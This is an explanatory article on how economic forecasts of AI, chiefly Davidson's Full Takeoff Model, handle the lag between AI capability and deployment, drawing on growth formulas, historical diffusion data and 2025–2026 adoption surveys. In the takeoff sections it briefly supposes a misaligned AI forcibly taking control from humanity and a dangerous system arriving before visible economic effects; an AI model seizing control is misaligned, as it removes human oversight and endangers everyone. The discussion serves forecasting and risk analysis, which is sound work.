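# Deployment delays in economic models of AI: explicit modelling or approximation

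## AI capability, AI deployment and the model in which the question arose

In economic forecasts of artificial intelligence, a deployment delay (or lag) is the time between AI becoming able to do a task and people using it for that task. Any forecast of AI's effect on growth has to include some assumption about these delays, because output depends on the work firms give to AI, which can be much less than the work AI is able to do.

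Preparing a presentation involves learning about the subject, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. Suppose an AI system can do the writing well if it gets a plan in a suitable format, but nobody at a certain consulting firm produces plans in that format. Instead, people talk the subject over, one of them takes notes, and a junior employee writes the slides from the notes. The AI could do the writing today, but the junior employee will keep doing it until the firm changes how it plans, which may take months or years. The outline of this example comes from the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published.

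A forecast can explicitly model the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and people using it for that task, or it can leave the delay out and adjust another number so that the results come out roughly right. The question of whether the approximation is good enough came up over Davidson's growth model, the Full Takeoff Model. It matters there because deployed AI speeds up the development of better AI. If a consulting firm is slow to adopt AI, the loss is limited to the firm's own work, but if chip designers and AI laboratories are slow, every later AI system is delayed too.

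### From tasks to output

A task-based growth model treats the economy as a list of tasks. People do some of them, machines do others, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Davidson focuses on cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the human brain. For a plumber, these include finding out what is wrong and deciding what to do next, but not the purely physical work.

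Some tasks matter more than others, so Davidson weights each task by its share of all the pay that people earned in 2020. World GDP was about $100 trillion when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it went to labour, so a bundle of tasks for which people earn $500 billion has a weight of 1%. AI that could take over 20% of cognitive tasks could do work worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson keeps the weights at their 2020 values because automation changes each task's share of pay. Food production became a small part of the economy once machines could do most of it, while health care and education, which are hard to automate, grew in importance.

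The tasks are also complements: more of one makes up only partly for too little of another. A hospital that could process unlimited paperwork with the same number of nurses would be a somewhat better hospital, and no more than that. Economists often express this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [weighted average of y^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, y is the output of a single task, and ρ (rho) sets how well tasks substitute for one another. At ρ = 1 they substitute perfectly. When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks limit total output. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

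If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the people who did them move to the remaining share, 1 − x, so each remaining task has 1/(1 − x) times as many people as before. AI must raise output on its own tasks by at least the same factor, since otherwise it would not have replaced the people. Total output therefore rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). For example, output at least doubles if AI takes over half the tasks, and rises by at least a quarter if it takes over a fifth.

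AI can usually do much more than keep pace, because extra copies are cheap to run, but the gain is still limited. Because ρ is negative, y^ρ for AI's tasks shrinks to zero as its output on them grows without limit, and the total gain approaches 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5, that is 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

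All of this holds only for the tasks that AI actually does, because people are freed for other work only when AI takes over their tasks. If AI can do 50% of all tasks but firms use it for only 20%, the guaranteed gain is a factor of 1.25, whereas a model based on capability would give 2. The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces move to the remaining tasks at once, so it leaves out a second lag.

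Growth depends as much on how quickly AI automates tasks as on how many it automates. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considers the objection that machines have already replaced most of the work people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. He answers that automating 90% of tasks raises output at least tenfold, which amounts to growth of around 1% a year if spread over 300 years, but more than 20% a year if spread over ten. A delay that spreads the same automation over a longer period therefore lowers growth during the transition, even if AI eventually performs every task.

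### Inside the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the model on Bio Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can try other parameter values, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

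The model has a single yardstick for AI progress, the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × hardware efficiency × spending

Spending is the money spent on computation for the run. Hardware efficiency is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) that a dollar buys. Software is the quality of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If one operation with new algorithms achieves as much as ten did in 2020, software is 10. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so their growth rates add. In a worked example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each. With continuous compounding, effective compute therefore grows at 110% a year and increases a millionfold in about 13 years.

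A curve then links effective training compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^32 FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of these tasks and 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all of them. Davidson calls the ratio of the two figures, here 10,000, the effective FLOP gap. The gap determines the rest of the curve. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute adds more tasks than the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%, which puts 1% at roughly 10^30 FLOP.

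Nobody can measure the gap directly, and the evidence for four orders of magnitude is a mixed bag.

- OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took a training run about 300 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two further improvements of that size might carry AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which makes about five orders of magnitude.
- Brain size in humans suggests two or fewer, by way of a correlation between brain volume and IQ that Davidson admits to extrapolating "heroically".
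- If the hardest tasks require training in which the AI works for months on each example, the gap could exceed five.
- The trouble that firms have in handing over only part of a job argues for a smaller gap, and through this argument deployment delays get some indirect influence on the model.

Davidson treats anything from one to eight orders of magnitude as plausible.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the simulation's three CES production functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI. At every time step, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, uses it to determine how many tasks AI can do, and assigns those tasks to AI in all three functions. It then uses the resulting output to calculate software, hardware and spending for the next step.

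This creates feedback loops. AI that does part of the work in software research makes algorithms improve faster, and each doubling of cumulative research effort yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The same happens in chip research, where a doubling of effort has recently yielded about five doublings of computation per dollar. AI in the wider economy raises GDP, and with it the money available for training runs. Human investment in AI is also growing, so the effects of these loops take some time to become noticeable. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automation significantly affects software and hardware progress once AI does about 25% of the tasks, and affects spending significantly only at about 45%.

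Physical capital limits how much AI can raise output to some degree, because only machines and equipment can do some tasks. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise GDP about sixfold if the capital stock stayed the same.

In the model, investment moves to a faster growth path when the world "wakes up" to AI, which happens once AI could automate a large enough share of tasks. Investment therefore follows capability, whether or not firms have put the AI to use, although real investors might wait to see AI earn money. Scott Alexander, who explained the model for a general audience on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, considered the single wake-up date a modelling convenience and thought Davidson's guess of around 2034 was already far too late. In the notes to Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, Davidson lists a delay between hardware research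 and the production of the newest chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. The model has no similar delay between training an AI and putting it to work.

### The results of 2023

Davidson's main result is the number of years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. AI could automate a task if it is able to do the task and there is enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who does the task now, though the computing power requirement rarely makes much difference.

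| Calculation | Does AI speed up AI progress? | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Toy calculation | No | about 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | No | about 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model, best-guess values | Yes | about 5 |
| Monte Carlo simulation, median | Yes | about 3 |

The toy calculation divides a gap of four orders of magnitude by an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year. Progress in the full model is slower at first, because the model includes bottlenecks that the toy calculation leaves out, and then much faster once AI starts contributing. Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with parameter values drawn at random. The median time is lower than in the best-guess run, partly because the typical gap in the draws is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4 and because AI research may turn out easier to automate than the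 rest of the economy. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 3.6 years and 2045.

AI's own contribution makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster. A small calculation in the notes to Open Philanthropy's edition shows how such a number can arise. Let u be the share of tasks that people still do. Without help from AI, suppose u falls at a steady speed of 1, so that going from 0.8 to zero takes 0.8 units of time. With help from AI, let the speed be 1/u, the minimum gain from the task-based model. Going from 0.8 to zero then takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, and 0.8/0.32 = 2.5.

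The rows without AI's help are the most relevant to delays. Davidson describes the toy calculation as the case in which nobody ever deploys the AI and people use it only for demonstrations, which is an infinite deployment delay. The full model with human investment only is a more careful version of the same case, and the best-guess run has no delay. So within this model, and with everything else held fixed, a realistic delay should put the time from 20% to 100% between 5 and 12 years.

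How much a delay in deploying AI could slow its development depends heavily on the scenario. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* reports paired runs with and without AI's contribution. In the middle scenario, the figures are 5 years with it and 14 years without it (the summary gives 12). In a scenario where human-level AI is very hard to train, they are 15.7 and 63.6 years. With aggressive assumptions they are 0.4 and 0.9 years, so even a total failure to deploy AI would delay its development by only half a year.

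Forecasts have changed a lot since then. In their November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate from their group, the AI Futures Project, that getting from what it calls the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years at full speed. These endpoints differ from Davidson's 20% and 100%, so the estimate is not directly comparable with his 3 years. But a deployment delay matters more when the transition is shorter. A two-year wait before firms use a new system is a small part of a fifteen-year transition, but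 it is longer than an entire eighteen-month one.

### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Every figure in the table above is about capabilities takeoff, Davidson's term for the period in which AI goes from being able to do some of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Impact takeoff is the period in which AI's actual effect on the economy goes from significant to transformative. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines "significant" as adding about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, and "transformative" as a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate. One way to measure the length of impact takeoff is to count the years between world GDP growth of 5% and 20%.

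AI capability is easily confused with AI deployment. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, warned readers that "can automate" meant only that the AI was smart enough in theory, and that real automation would depend on companies adapting it to particular tasks. Davidson's condition is somewhat stricter, since AI can "readily" automate a task only if firms that wanted to switch could do so profitably and within a year. Firms may still not want to switch.

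Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff. It would be slower if AI became able to do everything within a few years but regulation and safety worries kept it out of most workplaces, and these obstacles eased only gradually over decades. It would be faster if firms took many years to adopt weak AI but only months to adopt strong AI, because the effects of the weak systems would then arrive late, close to those of the strong ones. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AI forcibly takes control from humanity.

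Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but he is more confident in his capability forecasts, because forecasting impact requires extra assumptions about regulation, scarce equipment and the work of fitting AI into the economy. That seems right, so the model's output figures warrant more suspicion than its capability figures. In the Monte Carlo simulation, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years when full automation is ten years from becoming possible, 8.4 years when it is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away.

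These numbers depend on the assumption that there is no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. For output to double in 0.7 years, employers worldwide would have to hand over each task as soon as AI could do it, and the workers it replaced would have to become productive elsewhere immediately. Davidson acknowledges that leaving out these lags strongly suggests the growth rates are too high.

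The missing lags could make the model's takeoff too fast or too slow, depending on how takeoff is defined, as Davidson explains in a note to Open Philanthropy's edition. If both endpoints concern capability, as with the 20% and the 100%, real takeoff should be slower than the model's, because early AI systems start helping with research later than the model assumes. If both concern impact, real takeoff could be faster, since delays may shrink as AI improves. The most worrying case mixes the two, such as the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to GDP until AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. The delay holds back the first event but hardly affects the second, so Davidson expects the interval to be many years shorter than the model gives, and possibly negative. A dangerous system could therefore exist before AI had much visible effect on the economy.

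Davidson partly accounted for delays by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap than he otherwise would have. A reviewer of the model doubted that a smaller gap could substitute for a delay.

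## What deployment delays consist of and how long they last

Whether a model can approximate a delay with a smaller capability gap depends on what happens during the delay and on its length. Most of the evidence on how long delays last comes from older technologies such as electricity, steamships and computers. Since 2023, governments and companies have also been measuring the use of AI.

### The stages of a delay

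The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, developing a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. If the model was already good enough for legal research when its training ended, the deployment delay runs from then until lawyers hand the research over to the tool.

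The developer first has to release the model, and testing it takes time. A laboratory may also not be in a hurry to sell its best system. Davidson points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a blog post that accompanied his report, that a laboratory might prefer to invest in building a better one.

After an AI tool goes on sale, a law firm's partners have to hear of it, try it, find the money for it and satisfy themselves that client files will stay confidential. Technicians then integrate it with the firm's documents, and the partners decide who writes the instructions, who checks the results and how to bill for work that now takes minutes. Lawyers have to learn which answers to distrust, and the juniors who used to do the research need other work. Some uses of AI also require new equipment, such as robots in a warehouse. A court or regulator may also have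 to decide whether AI may do the work alone and who is liable for its mistakes.

Much of AI's value seems to come from redesigning work. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. All 58 businesses were already customers, so the interviews provide little evidence about what holds back businesses that are not.

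Some firms skip stages. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employees sometimes use AI for their work when their employer has not formally adopted it. These employees avoid the wait for a purchase, but they get only the benefits one person can get without changing how colleagues work.

### Necessary and actual delay

Only part of a deployment delay is unavoidable. The necessary delay is the shortest time in which an organisation that made it a priority could put the AI to work on a task. The actual delay is the time deployment takes, including time added by caution, regulation, slow decisions and resistance.

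Suppose the law firm needs three months to choose and buy the tool, six months to connect it and rewrite its procedures, two months to train its staff, and nine months to get a secure server installed. A firm in a hurry orders the server on the day it signs the contract and does the other work while it waits, so the necessary delay is 3 + 9 = 12 months. A firm that does these steps one after another takes 20 months. If its partners also spend a year putting off the decision, the actual delay is 32 months.

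Different pressures shorten the actual delay and the necessary delay. A firm that is losing clients to a faster rival will stop putting off decisions, which brings the actual delay closer to 12 months but not below it. Getting below 12 months requires a change in the work itself. For example, a tool that runs without the new server would cut the necessary delay to 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 months. Davidson's condition that firms could "readily" automate a task, profitably and within a year, limits only the necessary delay, so a task can meet it and still go unautomated for a decade.

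Evidence on necessary delays is scarce because few organisations make AI their first priority. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies one that does, from the inside. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. But employees could no longer keep up with the agents. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so they began building tools to monitor the agents. Human attention can therefore limit how fast a firm hands work over to AI, even when nobody is reluctant. The necessary delay will probably be longer at most other firms, since Anthropic makes the AI, employs many engineers and is too young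 to have many old procedures to undo.

### Late effects that are not delays

AI can also be slow to affect the economy for reasons other than the time it takes to deploy.

An AI system that can do a task may still be too expensive to deploy. If it does the task as well as a clerk but costs twice as much to run, a well-managed firm will keep the clerk until the price falls enough, even if it could switch immediately.

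Bottlenecks may also limit output after AI is deployed. A hospital that can use AI to do unlimited paperwork has no deployment delay left for that task. If it has too few nurses, though, its output stays low for as long as nursing needs people, which could be much longer than any deployment delay.

Alternatively, AI may have benefits that statisticians miss. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a rash instead of paying for an appointment may be just as well off, but measured GDP goes down.

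These belong in different parts of a growth model. The price of AI depends on hardware and software, the bottleneck depends on how well tasks substitute for one another (Davidson's ρ), and the missing benefits depend on how the modeller compares output with official figures. A modeller who calls all three "delay" will expect the effects to appear after a certain number of years, which may be wrong for a bottleneck.

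Self-driving taxis show how hard it can be to separate deployment delay from other reasons a technology is not in use. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Most of the world's cities have had no such service since, but not all of that time counts as deployment delay. In a city with heavy snow, the cars may not have been able to drive safely, so the capability was missing and the delay had not begun. In a city where drivers earn little, a car full of sensors may have cost more than a driver. Where the cars could drive both safely and profitably, the time needed to map the streets, build depots and manufacture the fleet was necessary delay, and any further time the city spent arguing over a permit was part of the actual delay. The date when AI can drive a taxi varies from place to place, so a single date hides these differences.

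The same capability can have almost no delay for one user and a long one for another. A patient at home can ask a chatbot for medical advice on the day of its release, but a clinic that wants the chatbot to advise patients without a doctor has to consider licences, liability and insurance. Some of the clinic's hesitation may also reflect insufficient capability rather than deployment delay. If the chatbot makes more serious mistakes than a doctor, it cannot yet do the doctor's task. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists unreliability among the limits of AI and notes that errors make people less willing to use it where the stakes are high.

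Radiology is often cited as an example of a failed AI forecast. Nine years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them, according to the magazine Prospect. But the clinic also used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It probably employed more radiologists because they also do work that the models cannot do and because demand for scans has grown. However, a rule requiring a doctor to sign every report would have the same effect on hiring, and that would be a deployment delay. We therefore cannot tell from the number of radiologists alone which explanation is right.

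### Electricity, steamships and computers

Economists who expect long delays usually point to the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous as a parallel to computers. Around 1900, steam engines still provided around 80% of the power that drove machinery. By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors provided about 78% (Devine 1983).

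The productivity gains came even later than the motors. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labour used) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that last decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

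David and Wright attribute much of the delay in electrification to existing steam-powered factories. A steam engine drove a whole building through heavy overhead shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Factories first used electric motors to turn sections of these shafts, with each section driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the layout unchanged. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one department without stopping the others. But replacing steam-era plants was unprofitable while they still worked, so many owners waited until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

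Forty-five years is nevertheless too high an estimate of the deployment delay, because owners spent part of that time waiting for prices to change. Electricity became much cheaper for factories after 1914–1917, when large power stations and regional networks replaced generators at individual plants. Industrial wages were also 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. An owner who kept his steam engine in 1905 may have made the right decision. Firms got modest gains from adding electricity to the old way of working, and large ones only after they had rebuilt the work around it, and this pattern does carry over to AI.

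A single case might be unusual, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, but many recorded how much they used it later, for example the tonnage of their steamships. Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting date from the shape of that curve. In simplified form, their equation is

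log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where t is the year and T is the year in which the country adopted the technology. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth of use each year. That is a lot soon after adoption and little later on: ten times as much after five years as after fifty. If use is still rising steeply and quickly levelling off, the country must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and then looked for the T that best fitted each of the other countries.

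This method puts the adoption of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Across all technologies and countries, the mean lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010) and the median was 35. The method failed to produce plausible and precise dates for about a third of the country-technology pairs, partly because wars and other upheavals had distorted the curves.

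These lags run from a technology's invention until a country starts using it, whereas a deployment delay begins only once the technology can do the job. A lag of 47 years includes the time it took to make the invention reliable and cheap, and to reach countries that were poor or at war. It leaves out the time from a country's first electric motor until most of its factories had been rebuilt. The 47-year figure is therefore unsuitable as a deployment delay in a model of AI, but the trend over time is informative. The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend held both before and after 1950.

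Fink, Menéndez and Raffo updated these estimates for the World Intellectual Property Organization in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries. They found a mean lag of 41 years, but lags differed greatly between technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Mean adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
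| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, which adds up to a two-thirds reduction over a century. In advanced economies the decline is slower, about half per century. Solar power and electric vehicles are exceptions. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a silicon cell in 1954 and electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype in 1973. Both remained expensive for decades, so their long lags are again partly due to cost.

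The two-year figure for 4G counts everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, so it is limited evidence that AI will spread quickly. The rest of this research also distinguishes access from depth of use. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted a technology but fell further behind in how intensively they used it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, although they have caught up in mobile networks. These figures compare each country with the average rich one, so they cannot show whether rich countries now reach intensive use sooner than they used to. New technologies now arrive sooner, but it is much less certain whether firms also rebuild their work sooner.

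Personal computers arrived fairly quickly, but visible productivity gains took longer. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Some economists blamed the statistics, some thought people had expected too much of computers, and others thought firms needed time to develop the supporting innovations. David argued that these explanations were compatible, since a transition to a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce all of these effects at once. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, roughly a quarter of a century after the first microprocessor, compared with the 14-year lag for personal computers in the table above.

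### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services when the bureau first asked in September 2023, and that about 10% had by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and this change of wording raised the share to about 18%, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

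*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that use on the broader question grew from 17.3% of firms in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Health care went from 18.1% to 27.6%, so a heavily regulated sector was slightly ahead of the average, though a clinic counts as a user even if it uses AI only to write advertisements. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates for May of about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail. Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, against 23.3% of those with fewer than five, according to data compiled by the programmer Willison in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Willison also noticed that,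 following an executive order, the bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence", which may again make the figures harder to compare over time.

Other sources give much higher numbers.

- The financial technology company Ramp looks at what firms spend on AI services. More than half of the businesses in its data were paying for AI by September 2026, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports. The index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.
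- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of their firms used AI. They note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

Much of the disagreement between estimates of AI use comes from how they define use. Weighting firms by number of employees also makes a large difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

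Depth of use is a better guide to economic effects than the number of users, and AI use was still shallow. In the same census study, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist people with tasks, not to take tasks over. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but the average was 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a forty-hour week. Around nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

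The census study also gives some support to the lesson from the electric factories. Firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report a fall in employment. After accounting for functions and investment, the researchers found no clear link between a fall in employment and how widely workers used AI for individual tasks. These are correlations, and only 2% of firms reported any AI-related fall in employment, but the pattern would be expected if AI replaces labour mainly where firms redesign the work.

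AI companies publish usage data that are more detailed but cover only their own customers. Anthropic (2026) found that in November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on its Claude website and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software, up from 28% a few months earlier. Use of AI can grow without spreading to many new tasks, since firms may be doing more of the few things that already work. On the website, people still worked with Claude in 53% of conversations in February 2026 and handed the task over in the rest, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

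Over the same period, AI's abilities grew much faster than its use. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The top score thus rose sixteenfold in about a year, while the share of American firms using AI grew by a factor of 1.4. The index and the census figure measure different things, and a firm that already used AI in 2025 may use it far more in 2026 without changing the census figure. Even so, firms' use of AI is unlikely to have grown as fast as its abilities.

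Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT.

Another problem with the surveys is that the most detailed ones date from around the turn of 2026, when the best agents failed at nearly all of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If a firm had not handed such work to AI by then, that doesn't count as a deployment delay, because AI could not yet do the work. For abilities that appeared in the second half of 2026, the delay has only just begun, and nobody has been able to measure it yet.

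### Will AI spread at the old pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They accept that it may eventually be just as transformative, but people and institutions change slowly, so the speed of invention does not determine the speed of diffusion. Narayanan also stresses the large gap between models and products, since testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. They classify most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation, and think diffusion has barely begun.

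The surveys of how deeply AI is used fit this view well. If hundreds of millions of people use a technology and nine in ten executives see no effect on productivity, lack of access was evidently not what held the effect back. The view also explains why the number of ChatGPT users has been of so little use in forecasting output, since opening an account takes a minute and rewriting a hospital's procedures takes far longer.

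AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it is software. Electrification required power stations, cables and new buildings. AI needs data centres, but its users already own computers and phones, and a developer can send an improved version to all of them on the same day. The short lag that Fink and colleagues estimate for the internet suggests that this matters, even if the figure for 4G mostly reflects coverage. Anthropic's 2025 *Economic Index* describes early AI use as concentrated in a few places and tasks, like that of earlier technologies, but "on shorter timelines and with greater intensity", though Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

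AI appears to have spread faster than electricity, but the available figures are not directly comparable. About 16 years after a factory first used an electric motor, steam still provided around 80% of the power. Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, a quarter of American firms were using AI. The electricity figure measures how much of the work motors did, while the AI figure counts any firm that had used AI at all in the previous two weeks. Measured by the share of work it does, AI may not be far ahead of electricity, if at all.

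A stronger reason to expect a faster pace is that AI can help to install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, work out undocumented procedures from old emails, and teach the staff how to use it. It may also make some of the redesign unnecessary. The consulting firm whose AI needed a plan in a suitable format had to change how it planned. A more capable system could listen to the consultants' usual discussion, make the plan itself and produce the slides. If that is typical, the necessary delay gets shorter as AI improves, and experience with the weak systems of 2025 is weak evidence of how long later systems will take to deploy.

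Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reasonably reply that integration is only one of the stages. An agent can finish the software in an afternoon, but a regulator, an insurer or a works council may then take a year to approve it. People also have to check what the agents do, and this had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where nobody needed persuading to use them. Better AI could reduce the checking too, but only once people have good reason to trust it, and in medicine or law they may want years of results first.

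Davidson's own guess, in a 2023 post, was somewhere between the two. He expected capabilities takeoff to last about three years, but deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. His reasons were the usual lags in adopting new technologies, resistance from the workers and organisations that AI would replace, and caution about handing over decisions. He was not confident, partly because very capable AI might overcome these obstacles, for instance by honestly convincing regulators that wider use would help to cure diseases.

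The disagreement is largely about which stages AI can shorten. AI could plausibly cut the time needed to connect software and train staff from years to weeks. There is much less reason to expect similar cuts for clinical trials, changes in liability law or the construction of chip factories. Delays would then differ more between industries than they do now, with software companies adopting a new system almost at once and hospitals taking years to do the same.

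## How the Full Takeoff Model approximates delays

Davidson accounted for delays in two ways outside the equations of the Full Takeoff Model. First, he put a time limit into the definition of what AI can do. Delays reduce the impact of weak AI more than that of strong AI, so this narrows the effective FLOP gap and shortens takeoff. Second, he lengthened takeoff by about 30% after running the simulation, because delays also slow AI research by limiting how much early systems can help with it.

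### The one-year limit

Davidson's definition of "readily" includes a time limit. Organisations must be able to do the engineering and change their workflows profitably, and within a year if they make it a priority. This caps the necessary delay at one year for every task by treating any longer delay as a lack of capability. If firms would need ten years to install an AI system, Davidson counts the system as not yet good enough.

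The Full Takeoff Model caps the necessary delay at one year for every task and treats any longer delay as a lack of capability. For example, if firms would need ten years to install an AI system, Davidson counts the system as not yet good enough.

An example with invented numbers shows how this narrows the gap. Suppose AI trained with 10^31 FLOP could do 20% of cognitive tasks if firms had a decade to reorganise their work around it, while AI trained with 10^32 FLOP handles messy inputs better and could do the same tasks after a few months of preparation. The one-year limit then raises the training requirement for 20% of tasks from 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP. AI that can do every cognitive task can take over whole jobs without firms reorganising them, so the requirement for full capability stays at about 10^36 FLOP. The gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to about four.

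Work has to be reorganised more for weak AI because it can take over only part of a job. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that the tasks in a job are messily interconnected and that everything is set up for one person who knows the full context. Firms reorganise work so that machines can do part of it, but he thinks this typically takes decades. Open Philanthropy's edition of his summary cites a 2018 finding by Brynjolfsson that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of them in only a few, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from it.

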